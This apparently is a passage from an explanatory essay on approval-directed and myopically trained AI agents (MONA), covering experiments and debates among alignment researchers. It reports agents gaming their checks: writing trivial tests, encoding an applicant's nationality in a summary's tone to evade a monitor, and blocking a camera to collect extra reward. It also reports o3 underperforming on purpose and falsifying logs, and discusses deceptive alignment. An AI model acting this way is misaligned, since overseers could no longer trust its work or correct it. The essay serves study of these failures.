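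When the booking agent writes the shortlist, it has no incentive to influence how the traveller will rate the recommendation, but it still has an incentive to make the shortlist look better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues say that a MONA agent may gain by persuading a human rater that an action will turn out well.

The theorem describes what the training rewards, which may differ from the goals the trained agent learns. It also assumes that approval does not depend on later events. Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, has questioned whether myopic training prevents long-term planning at all. The next section examines his argument.

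### Writing tests and then passing them

The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, giving both methods the same supervision in each. In two of them, the agent was Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, and each task had two steps.

In the coding environment, the agent read a programming problem and wrote ten tests, each with an input and the correct output. It then wrote a program to solve the problem. A fixed copy of Gemini rated the tests for validity and correctness, but was not told to check whether they covered the whole problem. The program's reward depended on how many of the agent's own tests it passed, with a small penalty for long code. This setup represents work that people can only partly evaluate, so they rely on the agent to help define success.

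Gemini could already solve such problems, so the researchers prompted it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement through training. They trained ten agents with each method, using different random seeds.

The ordinary agents learned to write easy tests. After about 500 training steps, they typically repeated one trivial test ten times and wrote a program that did just enough to pass it. For example, when the problem was to sort a list, an agent tested only a list that was already in order, and its program returned the list unchanged. These agents earned high rewards but did badly on a separate set of good tests not used in training. The MONA agents earned less reward but did better on the separate tests. They also tried the hack during training, so they had the chance to learn it.

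Filan doubted that this success came from MONA alone. He argued that if the rater rewards only correctness, ten copies of an easy test should score as well as ten varied tests, so a MONA agent has no reason to prefer either. Lindner agreed with this argument, but expected that the agent would then keep its initial habit of writing reasonable tests. He also thought that the rater probably favoured more thorough tests, although its instructions did not mention thoroughness. The team had not run a version that rewarded only correctness.

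Lindner argued that real overseers would be like this rater. They might not understand a hack, but the preparation for it would usually look odd, and they would rate it slightly below an honest step. MONA still depends on that lower rating, though this is a weaker requirement than detecting the hack. If the traveller rated the padded shortlist at 6, perhaps because she likes having many options, MONA would teach the agent to pad it.

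### Hiding an applicant's nationality

In the second environment, the agent decided whether to accept synthetic loan applications. It first summarized an application, then made its decision from the summary alone. The correct answer was always to accept Welsh applicants and reject English ones. The applicant's cash flow, meaning whether income exceeded expenses, predicted the correct answer only 70% of the time. The researchers wanted an agent that ignored nationality, and a monitoring model penalized any summary that mentioned or hinted at it.

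The agent scored 1 for a decision that matched the answer and −1 otherwise. An agent that relied on cash flow could therefore average at most 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × (−1) = 0.4, while one that used nationality could average 1.

In five runs, the ordinary agents scored well above what was possible without using nationality, and the monitor rarely flagged them. The researchers then changed only the nationality on the applications. The ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, which showed that they were using nationality. They had learned to hide it in the tone of the summary, for example by describing the same finances more doubtfully when the applicant was English. The MONA agents scored about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing it did not affect their scores.

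The monitor's penalty may not explain why the ordinary agents hid what they were doing. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the agent earned more for mentioning nationality, and it still used the hidden method. They suspect that Gemini was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training began.

To check whether the hack needed both steps, they also gave the agents' summaries to an untrained copy of Gemini. Early in training, the ordinary agents did only slightly better than this copy, so their hack mainly exploited the way Gemini already responds to a gloomy summary. Later, the agents did much better than the copy, which suggests that training had adapted the two steps to each other.

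A MONA agent could in principle also use nationality by accident if its summaries happened to vary slightly with nationality, because training on the second step would reward it for noticing the difference. When Filan asked why this did not happen, Lindner guessed that the training was not strong enough and said it might happen with stronger optimization. He thought it less likely when the agent has to hide more than a single yes-or-no fact.

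### Blocking the camera

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid in which an agent pushes boxes towards a hole. The designers want it to push in one box. The task ends when a camera detects a box going in, but the agent gets 1 point for each box. It can therefore earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then putting both boxes in the hole. The environment represents an agent that tampers with the sensors its overseers rely on.

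To create the approval ratings, the researchers first computed a policy that pushes in only one box. They then rated each step by how well this policy would do from there. Blocking the camera doesn't help this policy, so that step gets no extra approval.

In the grid, the researchers varied the optimization horizon, the number of steps over which the agent adds up rewards. With a horizon of one step, which is MONA, the agent did not block the camera. As the horizon increased, it began to do so, first from starting positions where the hack took fewer steps.

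They also added random errors to the approval. Agents with a horizon of one step then performed the task less reliably, but a somewhat longer horizon could make up for this without leading to the hack. Lindner told Filan that the errors did much less damage than he had expected, but he considered random errors fairly benign because they are unlikely to favour one particular hack. A human overseer with a consistent blind spot could be a bigger problem, which the experiment did not test.

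To test whether MONA succeeded in these experiments only because its agents seldom came across a hack, the researchers started MONA training with a network that always blocked the camera. The network unlearned the hack and learned to push in one box. This is good evidence that MONA changes what the training rewards as well as what the agent happens to try.

Farquhar and colleagues also tested MONA on two agents bidding in a series of auctions. They expected ordinary training to teach the agents to take turns winning at very low prices, and MONA to teach them to compete. The ordinarily trained agents tried several ways of coordinating but settled into competing, as the MONA agents did, so the experiment could not show whether MONA helps.

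### Where the approval comes from

MONA's protection depends on how the overseer arrives at her approval. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers replaced the rater's judgement of each summary with a trial run. They gave the summary to a copy of the model that training did not change, had the copy make the loan decision, and used the resulting score as approval.

The hack came back because the frozen copy was more likely to reject an applicant after reading a negative summary, and the agent learned to write negative summaries for English applicants. The agent could no longer gain by cooperating with its later self, but it could gain by influencing the frozen copy. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its real consequences. They note that the trial run is conceptually related to decoupled approval,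 which a later section explains.

They went on to describe six ways of producing approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. Suppose the agent wants to hold a seat on a flight through Madrid:

1. The traveller predicts how she would finish the booking herself, and approves if holding the seat would help her. This is one of the safest options, but it rules out steps that are useful only to a better planner than she is.
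2. She predicts how useful the step will be if the agent carries on, without seeing what it does next. It can then use plans that she would not have thought of but can recognise as good. The researchers expect this to be the right choice in many cases, and used it in their main experiments.
3. She gets the forecast from a more powerful predictor, such as a prediction market or a team of researchers. The predictor may foresee a good result without telling her that a hack produces it.
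4. She finishes the booking herself in a realistic simulation, or in the real world, and bases her approval on the result. The agent can then gain by nudging her into completing a hack without realising it.
5. The agent finishes the booking in a simulation and she rates the result. The incentives are close to those of ordinary reinforcement learning, but the agent cannot profit from features of the real world that the simulation leaves out.
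6. She lets the agent finish the booking in the real world and calculates her approval from the final reward, as ordinary training would. This recreates ordinary reinforcement learning and gives no protection.

Developers would also weaken the protection if they trained a MONA agent using Christiano's idea of giving the imagined Hugh the benefit of hindsight. The researchers expect safety to decline along the scale, but they left testing this in a realistic setting to later work.

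A better forecast can be more dangerous than a poor one. Filan pointed out that an overseer is safe if she doesn't foresee that a step will lead to high reward, or if she foresees it and understands that the reward would come from a hack. She is at risk when she foresees the reward but not how the agent will get it. For example, she might approve of the agent setting up a company because she expects it to make a profit, without realising that it will do so by fraud. Lindner agreed that this could happen, especially with a prediction market, but thought that a person thinking through a plan would rarely be in this position. He said the team had no general answer to how an overseer should avoid it.

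### How long a step should be

Developers also have to decide what counts as one step. If the booking agent produces the shortlist and the recommendation in a single step, padding the shortlist becomes a single-step hack, which MONA does not prevent. Very short steps are easier to check, but they leave the agent less room to find good strategies of its own.

Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as the overseer can accurately evaluate, but safely smaller than any step in which the agent could do unacceptable harm. Lindner suggested to Filan that developers might let a research agent work for an hour and rate its approach, instead of letting it work for a day and rating the result. It is uncertain how short the steps would have to be for a strongly superhuman agent, and very short steps could severely restrict what it can do.

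Another option is to keep the steps short but let the agent add up rewards over a few of them, as in the experiments with the camera. A longer horizon usually makes an agent both more capable and more able to hack its reward, though not always. Lindner described a choice between two paths like these:

| Path | Reward at step 1 | Reward at step 2 | Reward at step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −10 | 100 | 91 |
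| B | −1 | 10 | −100 | −91 |

An agent that considers one step chooses A, because 1 is more than −1. One that considers two steps chooses B, because 9 is more than −9. One that considers all three chooses A again. A short-sighted agent can therefore do well over the long run by luck, and it can find a hack by accident the same way. So the researchers could not prove that MONA rules out multi-step hacks, only that it removes the incentive to look for them. They consider an accidental hack much less likely, and less dangerous, than one that training has optimized for.

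### When to use it

MONA does not address single-step hacks, so a chatbot that flatters its user in a single reply may still earn high approval. In the coding environment, agents sometimes wrote programs that listed the expected answer to each test. The penalty for long code discouraged this, but MONA did not. Farquhar and colleagues argue that developers can detect and fix single-step hacks more easily than multi-step ones, though they describe this as a pragmatic argument and not a guarantee.

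MONA also almost always lowers the measured reward, since ordinary training maximizes that reward directly. This is harmless if the lost reward would have come from hacking, but the agent may also miss good strategies that its overseer cannot appreciate, such as AlphaGo's Move 37 in 2016.

For these reasons, the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time. They thought developers could probably detect and patch those systems' hacks before the hacks did catastrophic harm, and they advised more monitoring first. They made an exception for cases where even a low rate of disguised failures would be unacceptable and developers did not trust their monitor to catch them all. In those cases, ordinary training against a weak monitor may teach the agent to evade it, much as a weak antibiotic selects for resistant bacteria. The researchers thought MONA might become necessary, though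 not sufficient, for much more capable systems.

The experiments support the basic mechanism well but provide less evidence about how MONA would perform in practice. The researchers designed each environment to contain a hack, and the language-model tasks had only two steps. Lindner told Filan that the team had hoped to demonstrate the method in a realistic setting but had not managed to. This was partly because the language models available when they began were not good enough at long tasks for any reinforcement learning to work well.

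### Replacing the ideal overseer with a learned one

The approval in Camera Dropbox came from a policy that already encoded the intended behaviour. Real developers would not have such a policy. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tested replacing this ideal approval with a learned overseer's predictions.

Heath began with the original team's released data. In these data, the ordinarily trained agent hacked its reward 91.5% of the time and behaved as intended 7.7% of the time, while the MONA agent hacked 0.0% of the time and behaved as intended 99.9% of the time. These figures confirm the published contrast, but they don't come from new runs.

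Heath's learned overseer consisted of two simple models. One predicted the probability that a step would lead to the intended behaviour, and the other the probability that it would lead to a hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second, so a step with probabilities of 60% and 10% would get 0.5.

| Training | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (released data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
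| MONA with ideal approval (released data) | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with the best learned overseer (Heath's run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

With the best learned overseer, the agent never hacked, but it seldom did anything useful. An agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence of safety. Heath acknowledged this and noted that the overseer's signal may have been too weak for the agent to learn from.

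The experiment was also very small. The best run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and Heath ran most versions only once. With more training, the agent might have learned to do the task, or to hack. The learned overseer also trained on examples that already identified which behaviour was a hack, an advantage MONA is supposed to do without. No larger independent replication of MONA seems to have appeared, so it is unclear whether an overseer that has to learn what to approve can guide an agent as well as the ideal one did.

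## Whether approved actions add up to the pursuit of a goal

If Hugh follows Christiano's advice and rates actions by their expected consequences, Arthur always takes the step that Hugh thinks will best serve Hugh's aims. Someone watching Arthur might see no difference between him and a goal-directed agent that shares those aims.

Richard Ngo developed this objection in 2020, arguing that approval of single actions and rewards for outcomes can favour the same behaviour. If so, training on approval has no clear safety benefit, and it makes the overseer's job harder because she has to predict results instead of observing them.

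### Turning rewards into approval and back

In myopic training, an action's score has to include an estimate of its later effects. The ideal estimate is the optimal action value, Q*(s, a). This is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. It satisfies

Q*(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ max Q*(s′, a′)

Here R is the reward, γ is the discount factor, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. If the next state depends on chance, the last term is an average.

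An agent trained on rewards does best by taking the action with the highest Q*. If Hugh's approval of each action equals Q*, an approval-directed agent makes the same choices. Ngo added that both agents would benefit from planning ahead, because planning helps them estimate Q*.

The argument also works in reverse. Let A(s, a) be any rule that gives an approval to every action in every state. Its matching reward is

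R(s, a) = A(s, a) − γ max A(s′, a′)

This is the same equation rearranged, with A in place of Q*. The table shows how it works for two actions when γ is 0.9.

| Action | Approval | Best approval in the next state | Matching reward | Reward plus discounted future value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 10 | 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| b | 8 | 5 | 8 − 0.9 × 5 = 3.5 | 3.5 + 4.5 = 8 |

Action b has the higher immediate reward, but an agent that maximizes long-run reward also counts what it can earn afterwards. Adding those later rewards gives the original values of 10 for a and 8 for b, so the agent chooses a, as it would if it followed the approvals directly.

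The agent's method must suit the kind of feedback it gets. *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace* (2021) discusses TAMER, an algorithm that takes the action with the highest predicted feedback. If a trainer gives TAMER plain rewards, it learns a bad policy, because it treats the feedback as already accounting for the future. In the table, TAMER would choose b.

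Ngo acknowledged that the matching reward can be hard to calculate, for example when there are too many possible actions to find the best one. He expected that anyone who could work out good approvals could still get very close to that reward. His equivalence also assumes that the agent can't tamper with the training process.

### What a matching reward shows

Alex Turner, another AI researcher, thought this argument proved too much. If Hugh rates every action with a random number and Arthur takes the highest-rated action, the formula gives a reward function for which Arthur's aimless behaviour is optimal. But this is no reason to expect Arthur to seek power. Turner concluded that any argument about the dangers of maximizing approval has to use facts about how the overseer chooses the ratings.

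Turner also pointed out that some approval rules have no matching reward if rewards can depend only on outcomes. For example, the traveller to Lisbon may disapprove of a false statement on a form even if it leads to the same booking as a true one. A reward that depends only on the booking would be the same for both statements. The formula avoids this problem by letting rewards depend on the action itself, but an agent that maximizes such rewards doesn't necessarily have a goal in the ordinary sense of an outcome it wants to bring about.

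Ngo answered that an overseer who wants a capable agent will have to rate actions by how much they help reach valuable states. Money, computers and influence help reach many such states, so the overseer will tend to approve of acquiring them. Turner had suggested that a dangerous policy would need many nearly independent approvals to fit together. Ngo replied that the approvals are not independent if the overseer judges every step by whether it leads to the same result.

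### Collecting berries

Rohin Shah, who later helped develop MONA, agreed that perfect approval could be converted into perfect reward, and that myopic training does not necessarily produce an agent that thinks myopically. But he thought small errors in a reward could encourage catastrophic behaviour, while small errors in approval were unlikely to.

They discussed an agent that collects berries. If it gets a point for each berry, it has a reason to acquire land and tools and to avoid being switched off, since these all lead to more berries. Ngo asked what would happen if a supervisor instead approved of actions to the extent that she expected them to lead to more berries. He argued that the agent would learn the same behaviour if her forecasts were right.

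Shah replied that when the supervisor saw the agent trying to take over the world to collect more berries, she would disapprove and the agent would stop. Ngo answered that a reward function can also penalize unauthorized attempts to gain power, if the person who sets the rewards is as able to notice them as the supervisor is.

Shah's case therefore depends on people being better at judging actions than at choosing rewards. His example was a boat-racing game. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes how an agent in this game was rewarded for hitting targets along the course and learned to drive in circles, hitting the same ones repeatedly without finishing the lap. Shah thought a person rating the agent's actions would not have approved of the circling, but he accepted that a person giving rewards directly might also have prevented it.

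He also cited *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017), in which MacGlashan and colleagues argue that the advantage function is a good model of human feedback. The advantage of an action is how much better it is than what the agent would otherwise do. The paper supports the idea that people naturally judge decisions, but it doesn't show that they judge well when a task is beyond them. Ngo thought its claim applied mainly to tasks where people already know what the agent should do. He expected people to find it much easier to reward a new strategy for its results than to work out the value of each step in advance.

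They also disagreed about how people make judgements. Ngo said people think largely in terms of outcomes. Shah thought people mostly follow habits and rules of thumb, and predict consequences only when they face something new. For example, most people reject killing one person to use her organs to save five others, and Shah doubted that they reach this view by comparing outcomes. He hoped amplification would make the overseer more intelligent than the agent, so that she could use standards besides predicted consequences. Ngo agreed that this was their main disagreement, and said the answer would depend on what happens during amplification.

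Ngo is right about a supervisor who cares only about berries, because she rates each step by how many berries she expects it to yield. Shah's reply works if the supervisor also has standards for how the agent may collect berries and applies them when she rates each step. A designer could include the same standards in a reward, but would have to think of them before the agent found a way around them, or notice the problem during training.

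### Waiting to see the results

Ngo later clarified that he had confused two ways of using an action's results. In ordinary training, a supervisor can give no reward when the agent sends an email, then reward the agent when a good reply arrives, and the algorithm assigns some of the credit to the email. Or she can wait for the reply and then rate the email itself. Ngo called this "semi-myopia", because the algorithm still credits each action only with its own rating, but that rating depends on the action's actual results.

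He thought semi-myopia would make approval more accurate but also easier to manipulate. Suppose a series of actions misleads the supervisor into thinking that the final state is excellent. If she gives each action a high rating for leading there, she reinforces the whole series, much as ordinary training would. A similar problem arose in the loan experiment by Farquhar and colleagues. When they based approval on a trial run, the agent learned to influence the result of the trial.

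Another commenter concluded that superficial features, such as whether an algorithm adds up several rewards, do not meaningfully distinguish myopic from non-myopic training. For example, developers could train an agent with ordinary rewards, then myopically train a second agent to imitate it. The second agent would get separate feedback on each action but still learn the first agent's long-term strategies.

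The commenter thought a useful definition of myopic training should support Shah's claim that small errors in feedback rarely cause huge errors in results, but did not know how to write one.

### Equal in theory, different in practice

The dispute combines three claims about training on approval and training on rewards: that they have the same optimal policies, that agents actually learn the same policies from them, and that they are equally safe when the feedback contains mistakes. Ngo's equivalence establishes only the first claim, and only when the approval and the reward match exactly, as they do in the table.

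Agents may learn different policies because real training rarely finds the best one. Shah pointed out that an agent trained on approval learns directly how good an action was, whereas one trained on the matching rewards has to work this out from what happens later.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, provide some evidence that the form of the feedback matters. They studied the optimal advantage, which is an action's Q* minus the Q* of the best available action. In the table, this is 0 for a and 8 − 10 = −2 for b. They proved that using exact optimal advantages as rewards leaves an agent's optimal policies unchanged, because the most it can earn in future is always 0. But in 100 small simulated tasks, a standard algorithm learned faster from these advantages than from the original rewards.

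An error in a reward can also have a larger effect than an equal error in approval. Suppose someone sets the reward for an action 1 point too high, and the agent can repeat the action forever. If the discount factor γ is 0.9, the agent overvalues doing so by 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 10 points. If Hugh's approval of the action is 1 point too high, the agent overvalues it by only 1 point each time it chooses.

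This supports Shah, but only if Hugh's errors stay small. Ngo argued that the important error is in the process that produces the approval. If Hugh wrongly believes that each repetition brings an extra point, and adds up the future points himself, his approval will also be 10 points too high. Approval therefore protects better against isolated misjudgements than against a mistake about what is worth pursuing. The commenter who discussed superficial features made a similar distinction about assistants who answer one another's questions. Independent errors in their answers may do little harm, but a wrong conclusion about human values could affect everything that depends on it.

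Another problem arises if developers use approval as a reward without converting it. Suppose the traveller's agent can book a flight, which has an approval of 0.5 and ends the task, or refresh the page, which has an approval of 0.1. An approval-directed agent books the flight. An agent that maximises the undiscounted sum of these scores can get more by refreshing the page six times, and the most by never booking. Converting the approvals would remove this incentive. The reward for refreshing would be 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4, where the 0.5 is subtracted because the agent can still book afterwards.

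Knox and colleagues tested this kind of failure in 90 small gridworlds, using simulated preferences. They compared agents that took the action with the highest estimated advantage to agents that treated the estimated advantages as rewards. The two performed differently in only 75 of 1,080 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers could predict which would do better from whether the agent could gain by looping and whether the task was supposed to end. Treating the estimates as rewards was therefore usually harmless in these tasks, but it could make an agent avoid finishing, or finish when it should have continued.

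Marklund and colleagues show that the result can be much worse. Suppose an agent earns 20 points for reaching a goal but first has to pass through a stage where it loses 1 point, and each round takes 100 steps. The best policy earns (20 − 1) / 100 = 0.19 points per step. Now suppose the learned reward gives the intermediate stage 1 point because it leads to the goal. Under that reward, staying at the intermediate stage earns 1 point per step, while completing the round earns only (20 + 1) / 100 = 0.21. An agent that stays there actually loses 1 point per step. They also prove that even a slight confusion of this kind can lead to the worst possible policy if the goal is valuable enough and the agent can reach it only rarely.

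They also describe an agent in the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* that had to use a ladder to reach a key. Its learned reward gave it credit for climbing, and it stayed at the top of the ladder. These examples show that the same judgements can be safe for an agent that compares actions and unsafe for one that accumulates scores. They don't contradict Ngo's equivalence, because nobody subtracted the future value from the feedback.

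### Goals the overseer can foresee

For approval to equal Q*, the overseer, Hugh, must know the best result that could follow from every action. A real Hugh knows much less, so Arthur behaves like a goal-directed agent with Hugh's aims but only Hugh's foresight.

Approved actions are mostly meant to add up to the pursuit of a goal. The traveller wants her agent to hold a seat today because she will need it on Monday, and she would have little use for an agent whose actions did not add up to a trip. Farquhar and colleagues want an agent's foresight to make sense to its overseer. They argue that a MONA agent has no reason to learn opaque strategies, since these would earn no extra approval and would probably have additional drawbacks.

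The danger comes from effects that the overseer does not foresee. Suppose the agent asks for access to the traveller's calendar, then her email, then her bank account. If she approves all three requests after considering everything the agent could do with this access and how she could withdraw it, the agent gains power as part of a plan she understands. But if she only considers how each request helps with the next booking, she may give the agent far more power than she meant to.

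Ngo doubted that a supervisor could foresee enough to train a capable agent without also exposing herself to manipulation. He imagined an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include pro-AI propaganda. To rate the first paragraph, the supervisor predicts the rest of the book. If her prediction is detailed enough to include the propaganda, the propaganda may persuade her, and she will approve of the opening that leads to it. Ngo thought that a prediction too vague to include the propaganda would probably also be too vague for her to judge which opening leads to a bestseller. A supervisor who wants an agent to build a rocket may also need detailed foresight, such as knowing which bolts the agent will need months later.

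This objection is serious when the value of a step depends on details far in the future, but less convincing when the overseer can judge the step on more general grounds, such as whether it follows a sound design or keeps later choices open. She may also predict that a novel will contain propaganda, recognise that the propaganda will help it sell, and still disapprove.

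## Whether the trained system plans for ends of its own

One program can play noughts and crosses by searching through possible continuations before each move, and another by looking up each move in a giant table. They may play identically, but only the first works out what its moves lead to. *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* compares this example, from Shah, to the distinction in psychology between goal-directed behaviour, which depends on knowing the consequences of actions, and habits, which a stimulus sets off more or less automatically. Shah thinks there is a smooth spectrum between the two.

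Arthur might likewise take only steps that Hugh rates highly and still be a consequentialist optimizer, a system that searches for the actions that best bring about some future state, whether or not anyone approves of them. Hugh might not notice until the best actions for reaching that state were no longer the ones he would rate highly.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked when a trained network will itself be an optimizer, and how its objective will then differ from the one its developers used in training. They explain that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, not its behaviour. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimizer, because it doesn't search for ways to do so.

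### How a planner could arise

Predicting Hugh may require planning. If Arthur runs a calculation because he expects it to help him predict a rating, he is pursuing a goal internally while looking approval-directed from outside. Hugh also makes plans, so an accurate model of him must represent planning. IssaRice's *Possibility of act-based agents* quotes a worry that a predictor might simulate planners in so much detail that they try to break out. A related worry is that planners inside the predictor eventually overpower the approval-directed agent around them. Both worries are speculative, and the outcomes seem unlikely if Arthur's model of Hugh consists of rough generalizations.

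Training may also produce a system that wants high ratings for their own sake, because training strengthens whatever earns high ratings, and trying to get them works in almost any task. The traveller's agent would then book a good flight because she would rate it highly, and would just as readily book a bad flight that she would rate as highly.

Training may instead instil some other aim that happened to earn approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right. Similarly, a booking agent whose early users all wanted cheap flights might end up pursuing low fares. If it cares about future fares and understands that scoring badly will lead training to change it, it has a reason to earn approval until nobody can change it any more. Alignment researchers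 call this deceptive alignment.

According to *The alignment problem from a deep learning perspective*, rewards shape a policy's goals, but the goals ultimately depend on the internal representations the policy learns. A trained system may also do very little planning. *Two Tales of AI Takeover* argues that the usual stories about reward maximization and deceptive alignment both assume consequentialist planning, and finds various arguments for that assumption unconvincing.

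### Approving each step of thought

In *Approval directed agents*, Christiano suggested that Arthur's internal decisions could be approval-directed too. Arthur would run a calculation because Hugh would rate that decision highly, not because the calculation would improve Arthur's prediction. If Hugh's judgements are coherent, a series of steps he rates highly should lead to overall behaviour he approves of.

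Christiano thought this might work better than maximizing Hugh's approval. Suppose the traveller overrates any flight that the agent describes as relaxing. An agent that maximizes her approval might discover this and look for other words with the same effect. But an internally approval-directed agent needs her approval to look for words that mislead her, and she would not approve of that, so it does not look for errors in her ratings. It can still find one by accident, for example if she approves of a search through well-reviewed flights and the search turns up a flight that she overrates.

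An internally approval-directed agent avoids all-out maximization because its overseer disapproves of such maximization. A critic whom IssaRice quotes was not convinced and wanted to see the mathematics of what the agent does instead. Without that, the design might turn back into maximization, with the same problems.

Approval also can't govern every step, because working out whether Hugh would approve takes steps of its own. Christiano's example is a program that moves data between computer registers. If it first had to check whether Hugh approved, the check would involve moving more data, which would need another check, and so on. Christiano accepted that low-level steps must run without one. He pointed out that goal-directed agents also follow instructions and rules of thumb without thinking about their goal each time. The same rules would often suit both kinds of agent, since people decide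 what a program should do next by asking what end result they want.

This answers the charge that the idea is incoherent, but it leaves open what chooses the low-level steps. In a neural network, training chooses them, and nobody reviews them one by one. This was part of why Christiano initially doubted black-box search. Designers don't control the internals of an agent found this way, and he expected the search to optimize those internals to score well on whatever measure of approval it used. The agent also might not seek approval outside the tests, just as humans don't reliably maximize their number of descendants. Christiano noted that a search for agents with any particular goal faces similar problems. He later thought gradient descent could probably produce approval-directed agents, but the difficulty remains because an agent that only wants high ratings could pass the same tests.

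Internal approval-direction is therefore most promising when an agent reasons in steps that a person can read and rate. Even then, it does not cover the computation that produces each step.

### Caring only about one's own output

Evan Hubinger, lead author of the 2019 work on learned optimization, tried to define a safe way of thinking, as distinct from a safe way of training. In his tentative definition, an agent thinks myopically if its goal is a function of its own output across a Cartesian boundary, a line dividing the agent from the rest of the world. Such an agent's goal depends on what it outputs and not on the effects of that output.

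An agent might aim to give the answer that Hugh and his assistants would give. They may choose that answer for its effects over many years, so the agent can do well at long-term tasks without having a long-term goal. But an agent that wanted to match their answers as closely as possible over a whole series of questions might give simple answers now to make its later job easier. Hubinger saw myopic thinking as a solution to deceptive alignment.

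Hubinger cared much more about myopic thinking than about myopic training, and thought other kinds of training might also produce myopic thinking. Ngo and others agreed that myopic thinking would be valuable but doubted that myopic training was likely to lead to it. Hubinger did not contest this, but replied that his preferred scheme, in which an agent imitates an amplified overseer, needed myopic training anyway.

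One participant in the discussion asked what would make training favour a myopic imitator. Suppose Hugh's group wants to cure a disease. An agent trained to imitate the group could predict what the group would do to cure the disease, or it could simply try to cure the disease. If both approaches produce the same answers in training, they get the same score, which gives no reason to expect the imitator rather than the planner.

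Hubinger's definition also fits imitation better than approval. If Arthur's score depends on how closely his answer matches one that Hugh wrote independently, Arthur's answer cannot influence Hugh. But if Hugh reads the answer before rating it, Arthur can raise the rating by influencing Hugh. If Arthur wants high ratings, he then cares about his effect on the world outside him. Hubinger was sceptical of approval-based amplification partly for this reason.

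### Whether an agent that wants a high grade tries to fool the grader

In 2022, Turner argued that designers should not build agents whose main aim is a high rating from a grader. He imagined a mother who can make her son care either about working hard or about doing things that she would evaluate as working hard. In the second case, the son gains by finding behaviour that fools her. Turner's argument extends beyond tampering with a real grader. An agent that consults an imagined judge, such as the hypothetical Hugh, also benefits from any plan that the judge would mistakenly rate highly.

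Turner thought this ruled out approval-directed agents that choose from a rich set of actions. An agent with a few simple actions has little room to exploit its overseer, but he expected a clever agent that can write three paragraphs of English to find some text that exploits its overseer. He was about 90% confident that nobody would train a grader secure against an agent trying to fool it, even if the grader were reasonably smarter than the agent.

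Shah replied that Turner was comparing a success with a failure. Turner assumed that the mother had given her son the right values, but not that designers had built a reliable grader. Shah imagined a son with slightly wrong values who loves difficult work, so he takes ever harder courses and gets worse grades. Instilling the right values by training also requires accurate evaluation, because someone has to reward the right behaviour. Shah thought a grader might work well enough if it could recognise plans that would trick it and rate them low.

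Turner answered that the two agents would think of different plans. An agent reinforced for raising a grader's output would have learned a lot about the grader, and might well consider studying how it works. An agent that had learned to value hard work would be much less likely to think of this. Shah accepted that the agents would have different histories, but did not see why one had to be safer. Turner admitted that he had not found a satisfactory definition of the agents he objected to, which makes it hard to tell how many designs his argument covers.

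The simplest version of Christiano's proposal may not produce a system that plans for ends of its own. In an earlier discussion, one researcher considered an agent that learns to predict approval from examples. Training makes its predictions more accurate but never selects for policies that maximize approval. The researcher thought that only a very specific kind of policy pursues instrumental subgoals such as power, and that such policies are vanishingly unlikely except when training maximizes a signal, which reliably produces them. On this view, errors in the predictor should make the agent perform worse without turning it against people.

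This argument seems right about the drive to deceive. If the agent compares many actions, it will still tend to pick ones that the predictor overrates, but no part of it plans to create those errors. Developers lose this protection if they train another network with the predictor's output as its reward, because they are then selecting that network for getting high predictions.

### Reasoning about graders

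Experiments with language models provide some evidence about whether training makes systems seek their graders' approval. In a March 2026 post on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya described looking for "metagaming" in o3, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. Metagaming is reasoning about rewards, grading or oversight outside the scenario the model has been given. They studied o3 during reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities, before any safety training.

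Early in training, the model wrote in 2% of alignment-test samples that it might be in such a test. Later it did so in 20.6%, although the training included no alignment tests. Metagaming in general increased in tests of both alignment and capability. Longer reasoning does not explain this, because metagaming also increased in a task where reasoning length stayed about the same.

The researchers also compared the late checkpoint, a copy of the model saved near the end of this training, with the version of o3 that OpenAI deployed after alignment training.

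| Test | Metagaming in late checkpoint | Metagaming in deployed model | Misaligned actions in late checkpoint | Misaligned actions in deployed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the model underperforms on purpose when a high score would block its deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% | 1.7% | 10.8% |
| Whether it falsifies logs to avoid a penalty | 54.9% | 2.7% | 95.2% | 0.7% |

The improvement in the log test is hard to interpret. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. The researchers were still working on how to tell which had happened.

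A model can also think about a grader without wanting its approval. A reply in the discussion of *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight* said that on ordinary tasks such as fixing bugs, the model's reasoning was often "obsessed" with what a grader might check. The reply added that this leaves open whether the model reasons this way as a means to some other end.

Written reasoning may also justify a choice without causing it. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained a small OpenAI model, gpt-oss-20b, to follow rules that included avoiding harm. They then rewarded it for answering harmful requests disguised as mathematics problems. After 120 training steps, it answered these requests about as often as a copy that had never learned the rules. In 92% of its harmful answers, its reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, compared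 with 34% for the other copy. This is a problem for internal approval-direction because an overseer who rates written thoughts could approve excuses.

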